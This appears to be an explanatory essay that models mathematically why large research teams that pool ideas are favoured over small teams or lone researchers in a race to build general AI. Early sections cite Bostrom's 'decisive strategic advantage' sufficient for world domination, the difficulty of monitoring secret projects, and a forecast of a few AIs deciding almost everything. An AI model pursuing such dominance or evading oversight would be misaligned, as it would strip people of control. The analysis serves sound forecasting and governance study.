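# Why large research teams are favoured to build a powerful system first when several ideas are needed

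## The question of who builds it first, and the probability needed to answer it

Some technologies become possible only after several separate discoveries. A general AI, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, may be one of them. Suppose it is, and that a few of the discoveries are still missing. A lone researcher, a group of five or a laboratory of a thousand can look for them, and whoever first holds the full set can build the system. How much does a team's size improve its chance of being first?

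In a simple probability model, if the members of a large team share whatever they find, the team's chance of beating a smaller rival is greater than its share of the researchers when more than one discovery is missing. This advantage grows with the number of missing discoveries. When only one is missing, the team's chance equals its share.

A *key idea* is a discovery without which nobody can build the system, and *k* is the number of key ideas still needed. A team *pools* its ideas if every member can immediately use any idea another member finds.

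### Why the size of the winner matters

*Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), asks how large the successful project would be, in a chapter on whether one project could gain a large enough lead to dictate the future. His answer depends on the route to superintelligence. He expected whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a human brain into software, to need a large project because it would take many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. A superintelligence made out of better-connected people and organisations would be larger still and include much of the world economy. He was much less sure about AI proper. It might take "a very large research program", or a small group might manage it, and he would not exclude a lone hacker, since one person might supply the last critical idea after decades of work by others. Bostrom did not assign probabilities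 to these possibilities, which the probability model offers a way to do.

Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient for complete world domination", according to *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a summary of that chapter written for an online reading group. In the historical cases he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If progress accelerates near the end, a project that starts this final stage just behind the leader could still be far less capable when the leader finishes.

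Project size also affects oversight. According to Grace's summary, authorities might find it easy to monitor very large projects but hard to trace small ones designed to be secret from the outset. Officials might also fail to notice a project, for instance if firms and academics fought the view that their research was dangerous. A government that thinks a lone hacker has a real chance of building the system first therefore has to monitor far more widely than one that expects the winner to be among three or four giant laboratories.

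Bostrom distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. Thousands of employees may answer to a handful of executives. Or, as Grace points out, a company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each with its own goals, and the system would then act on behalf of much of society. A calculation of who finishes first includes only the people looking for ideas, and a large team can finish first even if very few people control the project.

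The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects something like that. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten minds "get to decide almost everything". If he is right, it matters a great deal how many companies get that far and who sets the values of their systems.

The number of builders may also affect how recklessly they build. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that choose what share of their computing power to spend on research. When three laboratories race, they spend 50% on research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. With two, those figures fall to 11% and 53%. The 50% share for three laboratories is an assumption that determines the strength of the contest in the model, so I would not put much weight on the 75% by itself. The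 difference between three laboratories and two is more interesting, though it depends on the same assumption.

The question of who builds the system first has practical consequences for agreements between laboratories. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. A handful of laboratories could conceivably sign such a deal, but it would not bind a builder nobody had heard of.

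### Ideas that arrive at random

Calculating a team's odds of building the system first requires an assumption about how ideas arrive. The simplest is that they arrive at random, at a constant average rate. For illustration, a researcher who finds one key idea every ten years on average has an *idea rate*, written λ, of 0.1 per year. Her chance of finding a key idea in any given week is about 1 in 520, and it is the same in her first week as in her five-hundredth.

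The interval between tosses need not be a week. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes*, a chapter of course notes, describes what happens as the interval shrinks. Repeatedly halving both the time between tosses and the chance of heads leaves the average number of heads per year unchanged. In the limit, the heads form a *Poisson process*, in which events arrive at random at a constant average rate, each independent of the others. Two events never arrive at the same instant, so the model does not allow for an insight that solves two problems at once.

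In t years the researcher finds λt ideas on average, and her chance of finding exactly n of them is

(λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Over twenty years her average is two ideas. But the average hides a lot of luck. Of a hundred such researchers, each working alone for twenty years, about 14 would find nothing, 27 would find one idea, 27 two and 18 three, and the other 14 would find four or more. All of them are equally good.

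The wait for the next idea varies just as much. The chance that the researcher is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), because each short interval reduces that chance by the same small proportion. Mathematicians call this an *exponential waiting time*. Its average is 1/λ, which is ten years here. Half of such waits end within seven years, and about one in seven lasts more than twenty.

When a wait is exponential, the time already spent waiting doesn't change how much longer it is likely to last. The MIT notes illustrate this with a bus stop. If a bus comes exactly every 16 minutes, someone who has waited 15 minutes knows it will arrive within the next minute. If the wait is exponential, the likely time remaining after 15 minutes is the same as it was on arrival. The notes also describe a bus that often breaks down, so a long wait suggests a longer one to come.

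Research could resemble any of these. Someone who works steadily through a finite list of approaches gets closer with each failure, like the passenger with a timetable. In a field where nobody knows how hard the problem is, ten years without success suggest that it is very hard, so the broken-down bus is the better comparison. The exponential wait falls between these two cases. It assumes that past failures carry no information about how much longer success will take. This is a strong assumption, and its main advantage is that it makes the calculations easy.

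### Adding searchers together

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a colour-blind person watching a red bulb and a green bulb that both flash at random. If the bulbs are independent, the person sees a single Poisson process whose rate is the sum of the two rates. If the red bulb flashes three times an hour on average and the green bulb twice, the person sees an average of five flashes an hour, with an average wait of 12 minutes.

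No flash has come by time t only if both the red bulb and the green bulb have stayed dark. If the bulbs are independent, those probabilities multiply, and e^(−λ₁t) times e^(−λ₂t) is e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)t), so the wait for the first flash is exponential at the combined rate.

Researchers' idea rates add in the same way. Anders Sandberg's *Adding cooks to the broth* therefore multiplies the idea rate by N for a team of N researchers. Ten researchers, each with an idea rate of 0.1 per year, together average one key idea per year. The average wait for the first idea falls from ten years for one researcher to one year for the team. The chance of having at least one idea within the first year rises from 9.5% to 63%. This is less than a tenfold increase because in some years two or more researchers have an idea, and only the first counts towards this chance.

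All this assumes that the searchers work independently. If ten people pursue the same wrong idea, their combined rate of discovery is not ten times that of one person.

### A race for a single idea

Now let k be 1, and set a team of ten against one rival of equal ability. Whoever finds the idea first wins.

Another lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare supplies the calculation. Suppose the colour-blind person has just seen a flash. What is the chance that it was red? In a tiny interval of length δ, the red bulb flashes with probability λ₁δ, and one bulb or the other flashes with probability (λ₁ + λ₂)δ. The chance that the flash was red is the ratio of the two:

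λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂)

For the team λ₁ is 10λ, and for the rival λ₂ is λ, so the team wins with probability 10λ/(10λ + λ) = 10/11, or about 91%.

The idea rate has cancelled out, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't affect the team's chance of finding the idea first. With λ at 0.1 per year, somebody finds the idea after eleven months on average. If the problem were a hundred times harder, the average wait would be 91 years, but the team's chance would still be 10 in 11. The chance that the lone researcher made the discovery is also the same whether it comes in the first week or after fifty years.

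Counting the people gives the same answer. Eleven equally able people are searching, ten on the team and one alone, and each is equally likely to find the idea first, so the team wins 10 times in 11. If the ten were split into two separate teams of five, each team would win 5 times in 11, so merging them only adds their chances together. Pooling ideas gives the merged team no further advantage, because the race ends as soon as someone finds the one idea needed.

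A team can therefore be by far the largest in the field and still be unlikely to win. A team of ten competing against ninety people who each work alone has a 10% chance. Each of those people has only a 1% chance, but one of them will probably win.

Economists reached this rule by studying patent races. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, describe Loury's 1979 model, in which firms invest in research and the time each firm takes to make its discovery is exponentially distributed. A firm's chance of winning is its effort divided by the total effort of all firms. For this to hold, effort must be measured so that it is proportional to the firm's rate of discovery. If a firm doubles its budget and its rate rises by only half, its effort in this formula also rises by only half.

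A deadline lowers each firm's chance of winning but doesn't change the ratio between them. In the version with a cut-off date that Drugov and colleagues set out, each firm's share is multiplied by the probability that anyone succeeds in time. If the team of ten and its rival have one year and λ is 0.1, the team has a 61% chance of finding the idea first and the rival has a 6% chance. In the remaining third of cases, nobody finds it in time. The team is still ten times as likely to win as the rival.

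The proportional rule also holds when speed doesn't matter. Drugov and colleagues also discuss a 1999 model by Fullerton and McAfee in which contestants draw ideas of varying quality from a common pool and the best idea wins. If one contestant draws ten ideas and its rival draws one, each of the 11 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the first contestant again wins 10 times in 11.

So far, a large team is favoured only as someone with ten lottery tickets is favoured over someone with one. Suppose the system needs two key ideas. Who finds the second idea is independent of who found the first, so the team has a 10 in 11 chance of finding each one. But the lone researcher has to find both ideas himself, while any two members of the team can find one each and combine them. Are the team's odds of building the system first still ten to one?

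## The basic model: the chance of finding every idea before a deadline

Working out which of two competitors will find two ideas first means tracking both their searches at once. It is easier to start with one team and a deadline. Suppose a team of ten has a year to find two key ideas. How likely is it to find both in that time, and how does that compare with one person's chance?

*Adding cooks to the broth*, by Anders Sandberg, answers this kind of question. Sandberg is a Swedish computational neuroscientist and, according to the EA Forum, a former senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. He supposes that a goal such as AI needs k key ideas and that every researcher has the same constant chance of coming up with one. In this *any-k model*, the team succeeds once its members have found any k ideas between them. Researchers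 never duplicate an idea the team already has, and they can find the ideas in any order. Projects that need particular ideas, or need them in a particular order, behave somewhat differently, but the any-k model is the simplest way to see why team size matters.

### From yearly tosses to a formula

Sandberg starts with something like a coin toss for each year. In any year a researcher has one idea, with probability p, or none. The chance of exactly n ideas in T years is then

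T! / (n! (T − n)!) × pⁿ (1 − p)^(T − n)

The fraction is the number of ways to choose which n years produced an idea, and the rest of the formula is the probability of each choice. If a researcher has ten years and p is 0.1, she has a 35% chance of having no ideas and a 39% chance of having exactly one. A project that needs two ideas therefore has a 26% chance of success.

Some forecasts of AI use a one-step version of this model. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains a model by Tom Davidson in which each calendar year is one trial at building artificial general intelligence, with a constant probability of success. One success is enough to build the system, whereas Sandberg's model requires k successful trials, each of which yields one idea.

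Sandberg soon drops the yearly tosses, because to get the chance of success he would have to add up the formula above for every n from k to T, which he calls "a real mess". The tosses also rule out having two ideas in the same year, which matters a lot for very unlikely projects. Someone who needs ten ideas in ten years would have to succeed every year, and if p is 0.09, the chance of that is about 1 in 29 billion. If ideas can arrive at any moment, at an average rate of 0.09 per year, the chance is about 1 in 24 million. This is more than a thousand times higher because a year with two ideas can make up for a year with none.

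So David Kewei Lin moves to a Poisson process, the limit as the coin is tossed more and more often. If there are n tosses a year, each with a λ/n chance of heads (an idea), the chance of no heads for t years is (1 − λ/n)^(tn), which approaches e^(−λt) as n grows. With λ at 0.1, the chance of going ten years without an idea is 34.9% with yearly tosses, 36.6% with monthly tosses and 36.8% in the limit.

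The team now finds the ideas one after another, and the wait for each is exponentially distributed. The newsletter *Adventures in Probability* simulates a stream of random events the same way, by adding one exponential wait to another. The total of k such waits follows the *Erlang distribution*. In a team of N researchers, each wait averages 1/(λN) years, so finding all k ideas takes k/(λN) years on average. Ten researchers, each with an idea rate of 0.1 per year, need two years on average to find two ideas and five years to find five.

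When k is 1, the wait is exponential, so the time a team has already spent searching doesn't affect its chance of finishing in the next year. When k is more than 1, that chance rises the longer the team has searched, because it is more likely to have found some of the ideas already. A team of ten that needs one idea has a 63% chance of finding it in any year that begins without it. If the team needs two, it has a 26% chance of finishing in the first year. If it doesn't, its chance in the second year is 45%, and if it still hasn't finished, its chance in the third is 51%.

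The chance of finishing by a deadline follows from the Poisson formula. By year T the team has found λNT ideas on average. It fails if it has found 0 ideas, or 1, or any number up to k − 1. Subtracting the chances of all these failures from 1 gives

P = 1 − Σ (n = 0 to k − 1) e^(−λNT) (λNT)ⁿ / n!

For the team of ten with a year to find two ideas, λNT is 1. The chance of finding none is 37%, and the chance of finding exactly one is also 37%, so the chance of finding both is 26%.

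In Sandberg's own, harder example, the project needs ten ideas in ten years and λ is 0.09. A team of ten researchers finds nine ideas on average in that time and has about a 40% chance of finding all ten. The average time to finish is 11 years.

Sandberg warns against simply comparing the deadline with the average finishing time, because a team working on a hard problem can be unlucky for a long time. The standard deviation of the finishing time, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is √k/(λN), or three and a half years for his team of ten. But the spread shrinks relative to the average as k grows. It equals the average when the project needs one idea and is about a third of it when the project needs ten, because some of the good and bad luck along the way cancels out.

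### One person against ten

A researcher who finds a key idea every ten years on average has a λT of 0.1 over one year. A team of ten equally good researchers has a λNT of 1. The table gives the chance that the lone researcher and the team each have all k ideas by the end of the year. It also includes ten people who work separately and share nothing, and who succeed if any one of them finds all k ideas.

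| Key ideas needed (k) | One person | Ten people working separately | Team of ten that pools its ideas | Pooling team's chance divided by one person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.47% | 4.6% | 26% | 56 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 0.15% | 8.0% | 519 |
| 5 | 0.0000077% | 0.000077% | 0.37% | 48,000 |

The team's chance falls steeply as the project needs more ideas. With one idea missing, the team will probably succeed within the year, and with five missing, it will almost certainly fail. But its advantage over one person working alone grows, because her chance falls much faster. When the team's chance is 0.37%, hers is about 1 in 13 million.

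MaRDI's *DLMF:8.8.E5*, an entry in an online catalogue of mathematical formulas, gives the size of each fall. Raising the number of required ideas from k to k + 1 lowers the chance of success by the probability of finding exactly k, because a team with exactly k ideas would have succeeded before but is now one short. The lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one idea within the year. Only about one in twenty lone researchers who find one idea also find a second, compared with about four in ten of the teams that find one.

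Ten people are more likely to succeed than one even if they never speak to each other, because any of them might find everything needed alone. When only one idea is missing, this is the team's only advantage. When more are missing, pooling ideas gives the team a better chance than ten people working separately. The chance is nearly six times higher for two ideas, about 52 times higher for three and about 4,800 times higher for five. In the five-idea case, having ten separate people instead of one raises the chance only tenfold. Most of a large team's advantage on a hard project therefore depends on its members using each other's ideas. Psychologists studying group problem-solving reached this conclusion by similar reasoning in the 1950s.

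### Why the advantage is a power of team size

The ratios in the table are close to a simple pattern, which a short derivation brings out. Instead of subtracting the failures from 1, add up the successes directly. The team succeeds if it finds k ideas, or k + 1, or k + 2 and so on. Writing m for λNT, the average number of ideas found by the deadline, the chance of success is

P = e^(−m) × [mᵏ/k! + mᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)! + mᵏ⁺²/(k + 2)! + …]

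This is the same series as MaRDI's *DLMF:8.7.E1*, apart from a factor of mᵏ. Each term is the one before it multiplied by m and divided by the next whole number. When m is small the terms shrink very quickly, so the first accounts for almost the whole sum. The factor e^(−m) is also close to 1. For a long shot, then,

P ≈ (λNT)ᵏ / k!

For the lone researcher who needs two ideas this gives 0.1²/2, or 0.5%, which is close to the exact 0.47%.

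Dividing the team's chance by one person's cancels the idea rate, the deadline and the k!, and leaves Nᵏ. If a team of ten and a lone researcher are both very unlikely to succeed, the team's chance is about 100 times the researcher's when the project needs two ideas, 1,000 times when it needs three and 100,000 times when it needs five.

Counting the ways to succeed gives the same answer. Suppose a project needs two ideas. In a team of ten, any member might find the first and any member might find the second, which makes 100 combinations. Each is as likely as a lone researcher finding both. One member finds both ideas in only ten of the 100. The other 90 involve two people and lead to success only if the team pools its ideas. With five ideas there are 100,000 combinations, and at least two people contribute in all but ten of them.

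The ratios in the table are smaller than this, such as 56 instead of 100 and 48,000 instead of 100,000. The lone researcher has only a small chance of success in every row except perhaps the first, but the team of ten finds one idea a year on average, which is too many for the approximation to be accurate. It gives the team a 50% chance of finding two ideas, when the exact figure is 26%. Finding more ideas than it needs doesn't help the team, because a year in which it finds four counts as one success, just like a year in which it finds two. If ideas were a hundred times rarer, so that each researcher found one every thousand years, the ratio for two ideas would be 99.

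The ratio shrinks with more time. If both sides have five years to find two ideas, and λ is again 0.1, the team has a 96% chance and the lone researcher has a 9% chance, a ratio of about 11. After twenty years, she has a 59% chance and the team is practically certain to have finished, so the team is less than twice as likely to have succeeded. The ratio has an upper limit of Nᵏ, and it gets near that limit only when the team is also very likely to fail.

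Sandberg concludes that extra people make a long shot "roughly exponentially more likely to succeed". This is loose, as he partly acknowledges by saying that the curve is not quite exponential and flattens out. If the chance grew exponentially with the number of researchers, each new one would multiply it by the same amount. In his example with ten ideas, the second researcher multiplies the chance by about 456 and the tenth by about 1.4. Part of that drop occurs because the team is no longer a long shot, but the multiplier would shrink even if the chance grew as a power of N, because going from one researcher to two doubles N, while going from nine to ten raises it by only 11%.

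A team's long-shot advantage does grow exponentially with the number of ideas the project needs. For a team of fixed size, each further idea multiplies the advantage by N. In the table, the factor is 8.5 from one idea to two and 9.2 from two to three, and it approaches ten as k rises. The advantage grows as a power of the number of people, so doubling a team that needs three ideas makes it at most eight times as likely to succeed, whether it starts with five people or five hundred.

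### When another researcher helps most

A team's chance of success can't exceed 100%, so the steep growth has to end. Sandberg plots this chance against the idea rate for his ten-idea, ten-year project and finds an S-shaped curve for each team size. Success is very unlikely at low rates, then the chance climbs rapidly and levels off near 100%. He places the climb where the idea rate is comparable to k/N, but this leaves out the deadline. A team of N finds k ideas in time T, on average, when the rate is k/(NT), which is a tenth of k/N for his ten-year project.

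Adding people has the same effect as raising the rate. The next table keeps λ at 0.09 and changes the size of the team.

| Researchers | Chance of finding ten ideas in ten years | Gain from adding one more researcher, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000043% | 0.002 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 41% | 12 |
| 15 | 86% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.6 |

Up to about ten researchers, each new member adds more than the one before. Economists call this increasing returns. After that, returns diminish, and by the twentieth researcher there is little left to gain.

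The turning point comes where the team is most likely to finish exactly one idea short, because only then does one more idea change the outcome. A single researcher who needs ten ideas will almost never find nine, so a helper who contributes one idea is very unlikely to make the difference. A team of twenty will almost always find more than enough, so it rarely needs another. The chance of finding exactly k − 1 ideas is greatest when λNT, the average number found, is k − 1. In Sandberg's example, the turning point is at an average of nine ideas, which is the average for his ten researchers.

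When a project needs only one idea, k − 1 is zero and there is no stage of increasing returns. One person with a λT of 0.1 has a 9.5% chance of success, and two people have an 18.1% chance, slightly less than double. Increasing returns begin at k = 2, where adding a second person at the same λT nearly quadruples the chance, from 0.47% to 1.75%.

Someone deciding whether to pay for another researcher should look at how many percentage points the hire adds to the chance of success, rather than how many times it multiplies that chance. The second researcher on Sandberg's project makes success hundreds of times more likely but adds only 0.002 percentage points. The tenth adds about 12 points while multiplying the chance by 1.4. When a project is very unlikely to succeed, hiring one more person is therefore hard to justify, though hiring ten can be worthwhile.

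Increasing returns also favour merging teams. Two separate teams of five have a 3.4% chance that at least one of them finds all ten ideas in time. If they merge into one team of ten that pools everything, the chance is 41%. In this model a merger never lowers the chance of success, since the merged team has every idea either team would have found alone. Merging helps most when each team alone would probably fail but the merged team has a fair chance.

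### Trading people for time or talent

Sandberg points out that researchers, years and idea rate enter the formula only as a product. Ten people working for one year have the same chance as one person working for ten years, or as one person who works for one year and finds ideas ten times as fast. In all three cases, the chance is 26% if the project needs two ideas and 0.37% if it needs five.

The figure of 48,000 compares the team with a lone researcher after one year each. If she had ten years, her chance would exactly equal the team's chance in one. However many ideas the project needs, having ten times as many researchers raises the chance of success exactly as much as having ten times as much time or talent.

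Taken literally, the product rule also gives absurd results. It treats 3,650 people working for one day as equal to ten person-years, and so gives them a 26% chance of finding two key ideas that day. In the model, a newcomer is as likely to have an idea in the first hour as in any later hour, and a colleague can build on it at once. Real researchers have to learn the problem first, and then explain what they found to people who may be busy with something else.

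Sandberg's formula assumes that ideas arrive independently and that a large team has no overheads. He says that both are far more complicated in reality, and that bureaucracy, for example, could change the rates. He guesses that the main result survives as long as such complications are small. When success is unlikely, they have to be quite small. If meetings and management halved everyone's idea rate in the team of ten, its chance of finding five ideas within the year would fall by more than nine tenths, from 0.37% to 0.017%. The team would still be about 2,200 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher working at the full rate.

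He advises a team that is unlikely to succeed to recruit more people, and a team with a good chance to think about managing its people better. The second part doesn't follow from the formula, because better management raises λ, recruitment raises N, and a 10% rise in either has the same effect whatever the team's chance of success. Improving management is the better choice only if it costs less than recruitment, or if a larger team would slow everyone down. Both are plausible, but the model leaves them out.

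Nobody knows the true idea rate, λ, for something like general AI, and this uncertainty affects estimates of a team's chance much more than comparisons between teams. A team of ten with a year to find five ideas has a 0.017% chance if λ is 0.05 and a 5.3% chance if λ is 0.2, about 300 times as high. Over the same range, the ratio of its chance to a lone researcher's falls from about 69,000 to about 23,000, a factor of three. The model is therefore poor at predicting when a hard project will succeed, since a modest error in λ can change the predicted chance greatly. It is much better at comparing teams, because most of the error affects both of them alike.

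However, 48,000 to one compares the two sides' chances of finding every idea within a year, not their chances of finishing first. When five ideas are missing, more than 99% of such years end with neither side having all of them. Both then keep searching, and the lone researcher has until the team finishes to find the rest.

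## The race: how the larger team's odds of finishing first rise with each required idea

A race has no deadline, so a slow year hurts the team only if its rival has a better one.

Suppose two teams each pool their own ideas but learn nothing from each other. Team A finds a ideas per year and team B finds b, on average. The next idea belongs to A with probability p = a/(a + b), as with the red and green bulbs. The waits between ideas are exponential and so memoryless, which makes p the same for every idea, whichever team is ahead. MIT OpenCourseWare treats two independent Poisson processes as a single process at the combined rate, with each event assigned to one side by a biased coin toss. Random Services' *Thinning and Superposition* gives the example of a counter that detects each radioactive particle with the same probability. The detected and missed particles form two independent Poisson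 processes.

We can therefore work out who wins without knowing the dates of the ideas. The race is a series of rounds. A wins each round with probability p, and the first team to win k rounds wins the race.

### The problem of points

Gamblers and mathematicians have long studied this game as the *problem of points*, which asks how to divide the stakes if the players have to stop early. According to Utah State University's *The Problem of Points*, the Italian friar Luca Pacioli published an example in 1494. Two equally good players agree to play until one has won six rounds, but they stop when A has won five and B three. Pacioli divided the money 5 to 3, like the score, but a fair division depends on how many rounds each player still needs. B could have won only by taking the next three rounds, which has a 1 in 8 chance, so A should get seven eighths of the money.

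Pierre de Fermat set out the general solution in a letter to Blaise Pascal in July 1654. If A needs r more rounds and B needs s, one of them must win within r + s − 1 rounds. Fermat imagined them playing all of these rounds, even after the game was decided, and counted the outcomes in which A wins at least r. The extra rounds can't change the winner, because r + s − 1 rounds are too few for both players to reach their targets.

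Fermat's players had an even chance in each round, which would describe only teams of equal size. In *On Moivre's Doctrine of Chances*, a set of letters from 1712, Montmort and Bernoulli discuss a new book by Abraham de Moivre that dealt with unequal players. De Moivre had complained that earlier writers "always set the skill of the players equal". Montmort, who was one of them, objected that de Moivre's second problem was the same as one in Montmort's own book, except that Montmort had given both players the same chance. A race between a large team and a small one needs de Moivre's version, because the teams' chances are unequal.

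When both teams start with nothing, A wins at the moment it finds its kth idea. By then it has found k − 1 earlier ideas and B has found some number j, which is at most k − 1. Those earlier ideas can come in C(k − 1 + j, j) different orders, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Each order has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ʲ, so A's chance of winning is

P = Σ (j = 0 to k − 1) C(k − 1 + j, j) pᵏ (1 − p)ʲ

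Fermat's method gives the same number by calculating the probability that A finds at least k of the first 2k − 1 ideas. A race to two ideas is therefore equivalent to a best-of-three match, and a race to four is equivalent to a best-of-seven. Schulte-Geers and Waggoner (2022), in *Balls and Bins*, prove that the two sums are equal by considering a coin tossed until it has landed tails a fixed number of times.

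When two ideas are missing, the team of ten can beat the lone researcher by finding the first two ideas, with a probability of 82.6%. The team can also win if each side finds one of the first two ideas and the team then finds the third. That can happen in two orders, each with a probability of 7.5%. The team's total probability of winning is 97.7%, so its odds of building the system first are 42 to one, up from ten to one.

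### What the odds come to

The first table is for a team with twice as many researchers as its rival, all equally able.

| Key ideas needed (k) | Larger team's chance of finishing first | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 74.1% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 3.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 85.5% | 5.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 93.5% | 14 to 1 |

The larger team's chance of finishing first rises with every extra idea needed, but slowly. With five ideas missing, a team half its size still wins about one race in seven. The effect is very small when the teams are nearly equal. A team 10% larger than its rival has a 52% chance of winning if one idea is missing, 56% if five are and 58% if ten are. Its chance would reach 90% only if around 360 ideas were missing.

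The lone researcher, or loner, does much worse against ten people.

| Key ideas needed (k) | Loner's chance of finishing first | Odds in favour of the team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 42 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.65% | 152 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.057% | 1,750 to 1 |

With five ideas missing, the lone researcher has about a 1 in 1,750 chance of winning the race. She does far better than under the one-year deadline, which favoured the team by 48,000 to one, because the team needs five years on average to find five ideas. Sometimes it needs ten or more, which gives her time to have an improbable run of successes.

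When two ideas are missing, the odds that the team finished first depend on when the race ends, unlike when only one was missing. If someone finishes in the first week, the odds are nearly 100 to 1 that it was the team. They fall to 55 to 1 for a finish at one year and 25 to 1 at five years. The ratio Nᵏ from the deadline version, which is 100 here, therefore describes only the start of the race. The overall odds of 42 to 1 are lower because many races last for years.

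Against a very large team, the loner's chance is close to C(2k − 1, k)/Nᵏ, since she must find k of the first 2k − 1 ideas and has about a 1/N chance of finding each. Her chance is therefore about 3/N² for two ideas, 10/N³ for three and 126/N⁵ for five. Doubling a large team cuts her chance to about a quarter if two ideas are missing and to about a thirty-second if five are. The team's advantage still grows as a power of its size, as it does with a deadline, but the factor C(2k − 1, k) makes the loner's chance higher than in the deadline version.

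Fermat's solution also applies when one side starts ahead. Suppose two ideas are needed, and the loner already has one and the team has none. She wins unless the team finds the next two ideas, so her chance is 1 − (10/11)², or 17%. If five are needed and she has four while the team has none, her chance is 38%. She is still the underdog because she needs ten years on average to find her last idea, and the team needs an average of only five to find all of its ideas. If the two sides were the same size, the one with that four-idea lead would win 31 times in 32.

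### Why luck counts for less in a longer race

A team twice as large as its rival takes half as long on average to find the required ideas, however many are needed. But as the number of ideas rises, the smaller team becomes less likely to finish first by luck.

Suppose the smaller team finds one idea a year on average and the larger team finds two. If one idea is missing, the smaller team takes a year on average and the larger team takes six months, but the wait for a single idea varies so much that the smaller team often finishes first. If ten ideas are missing, the averages are ten years and five, with standard deviations of only 3.2 years and 1.6. The smaller team is then unlikely to win unless it is unusually fast or the larger team is unusually slow. If a hundred ideas were missing, the averages would be a hundred years and fifty, with standard deviations of ten years and five, and the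 smaller team would finish first less than once in a million races.

As in the deadline version, good and bad luck partly cancel out over many waits, so the standard deviation of a team's total time is only 1/√k of its average. For the same reason, a best-of-seven championship series favours the stronger team more than a single game would.

All these odds assume that both teams find ideas at fixed rates. But *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) analyses a two-stage patent race in which the leading firm always spends more on research than the firm behind.

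### One team against as many separate researchers

So far the team has raced against only one loner. In practice there could be many, and the team has to beat the luckiest of them to finish first.

Suppose a team of ten races against ten equally able people who work separately and share nothing. Each side as a whole finds ten times as many ideas as one person. If one idea is missing, each side wins half the time. The team wins about 82% of the time if two are missing, 94% if three are missing, and 99.4% if five are missing.

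The separate researchers again waste most of their ideas. If two ideas are needed and one of the ten researchers has found one, the chance that the same person finds the group's next idea is only one in ten.

Larger groups of separate researchers waste even more of their ideas. When a team of 100 races 100 separate researchers and two ideas are missing, the second idea found among the separate researchers goes to the person who had the first only one time in a hundred. The team wins about 97% of these races. If each side has N people, N is large and k ideas are needed, the separate researchers' combined chance of winning is roughly C(2k − 1, k)/Nᵏ⁻¹, which is 3/N for two ideas.

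When two ideas are missing, about fifty loners would be an even match for a team of ten. Working out the number for more ideas requires estimating when the first of many loners is likely to finish.

### When the first of many loners finishes

Early in the search, any one loner is very unlikely to have all k ideas. Her chance of having them by time t is about (λt)ᵏ/k!, by the long-shot formula. Among M loners, the average number who have finished by then is M times as large. This average reaches one when

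t ≈ (k!/M)^(1/k) / λ

The chance that at least one of the loners has finished by then is about 63%, so that time is a reasonable estimate of when the first will finish.

Under the formula, extra loners help little when many ideas are missing. Having a thousand loners instead of one divides the average time by a thousand if one idea is missing, by about 32 (the square root of a thousand) if two are missing, and by only about four if five are missing. A thousand people who pooled their ideas would divide it by a thousand in every case.

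This is a version of the *birthday problem*, the problem of how many people must be in a room before two of them are likely to share a birthday. The answer is 23, far fewer than the 365 days in a year. Here, each day stands for a loner, and each person who enters the room stands for a new idea, had by the loner whose day is that person's birthday. If the system needs k ideas, the race among the loners ends when k people share a birthday.

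Gravner and Sivakoff (2015), in *Bootstrap percolation on products of cycles and complete graphs*, needed the general version of the birthday problem for a study of how activity spreads through networks. They show that if m people have birthdays spread evenly over n days, the chance that no k of them share a day is about

exp(−mᵏ / (k! nᵏ⁻¹))

The proof has people arrive at random, so each day has its own Poisson process, as each loner does. By time t, M loners have found about Mλt ideas in total. Substituting M for n and Mλt for m in the expression gives exp(−M(λt)ᵏ/k!), the chance that no loner has finished. This chance falls to 1/e, or 37%, at the time given above.

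The birthday version also shows how much effort researchers working alone waste. A thousand of them will find about 40 ideas between them before any one person has two, and nearly 390 before any one person has four, while a team needs only four in total.

### Ten collaborators against a thousand loners

The next table compares a team of ten with 1,000 loners, assuming an idea rate of 0.1 per year for everyone. The loners' times come from the rough formula, and the chances in the last column come from the full calculation.

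| Key ideas needed (k) | Average time for the team of ten | Rough time for the first of 1,000 loners | Team's chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 4 days | 1% |
| 2 | 2 years | 5 months | 7% |
| 3 | 3 years | 1.8 years | 25% |
| 4 | 4 years | 3.9 years | 52% |
| 5 | 5 years | 6.5 years | 75% |

The loners are more likely to finish first if one, two or three ideas are needed. With four the odds are about even, and with five or more the team is more likely to win, even though the loners outnumber its members a hundred to one.

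The rough formula slightly understates the team's advantage, because it overstates each loner's chance once λt is no longer small. The error is minor in this table but grows with k. If ten ideas were missing, the team would need ten years. The formula gives about 23 years for the first loner to finish, but the true figure is nearer 30.

Setting the loners' time equal to the team's average of k/(λN) years gives the number of loners who would roughly match a team of N:

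M ≈ k! (N/k)ᵏ

For a team of ten, this is 10 loners if one idea is missing, 50 if two are, 222 if three are and about 940 if four are. Each extra idea multiplies the number by four or five. Anyone who expects the winner to come from outside the big laboratories therefore needs to know how many people are working separately and how many ideas are missing. An increase in the number of missing ideas can cancel the advantage of having far more people working separately.

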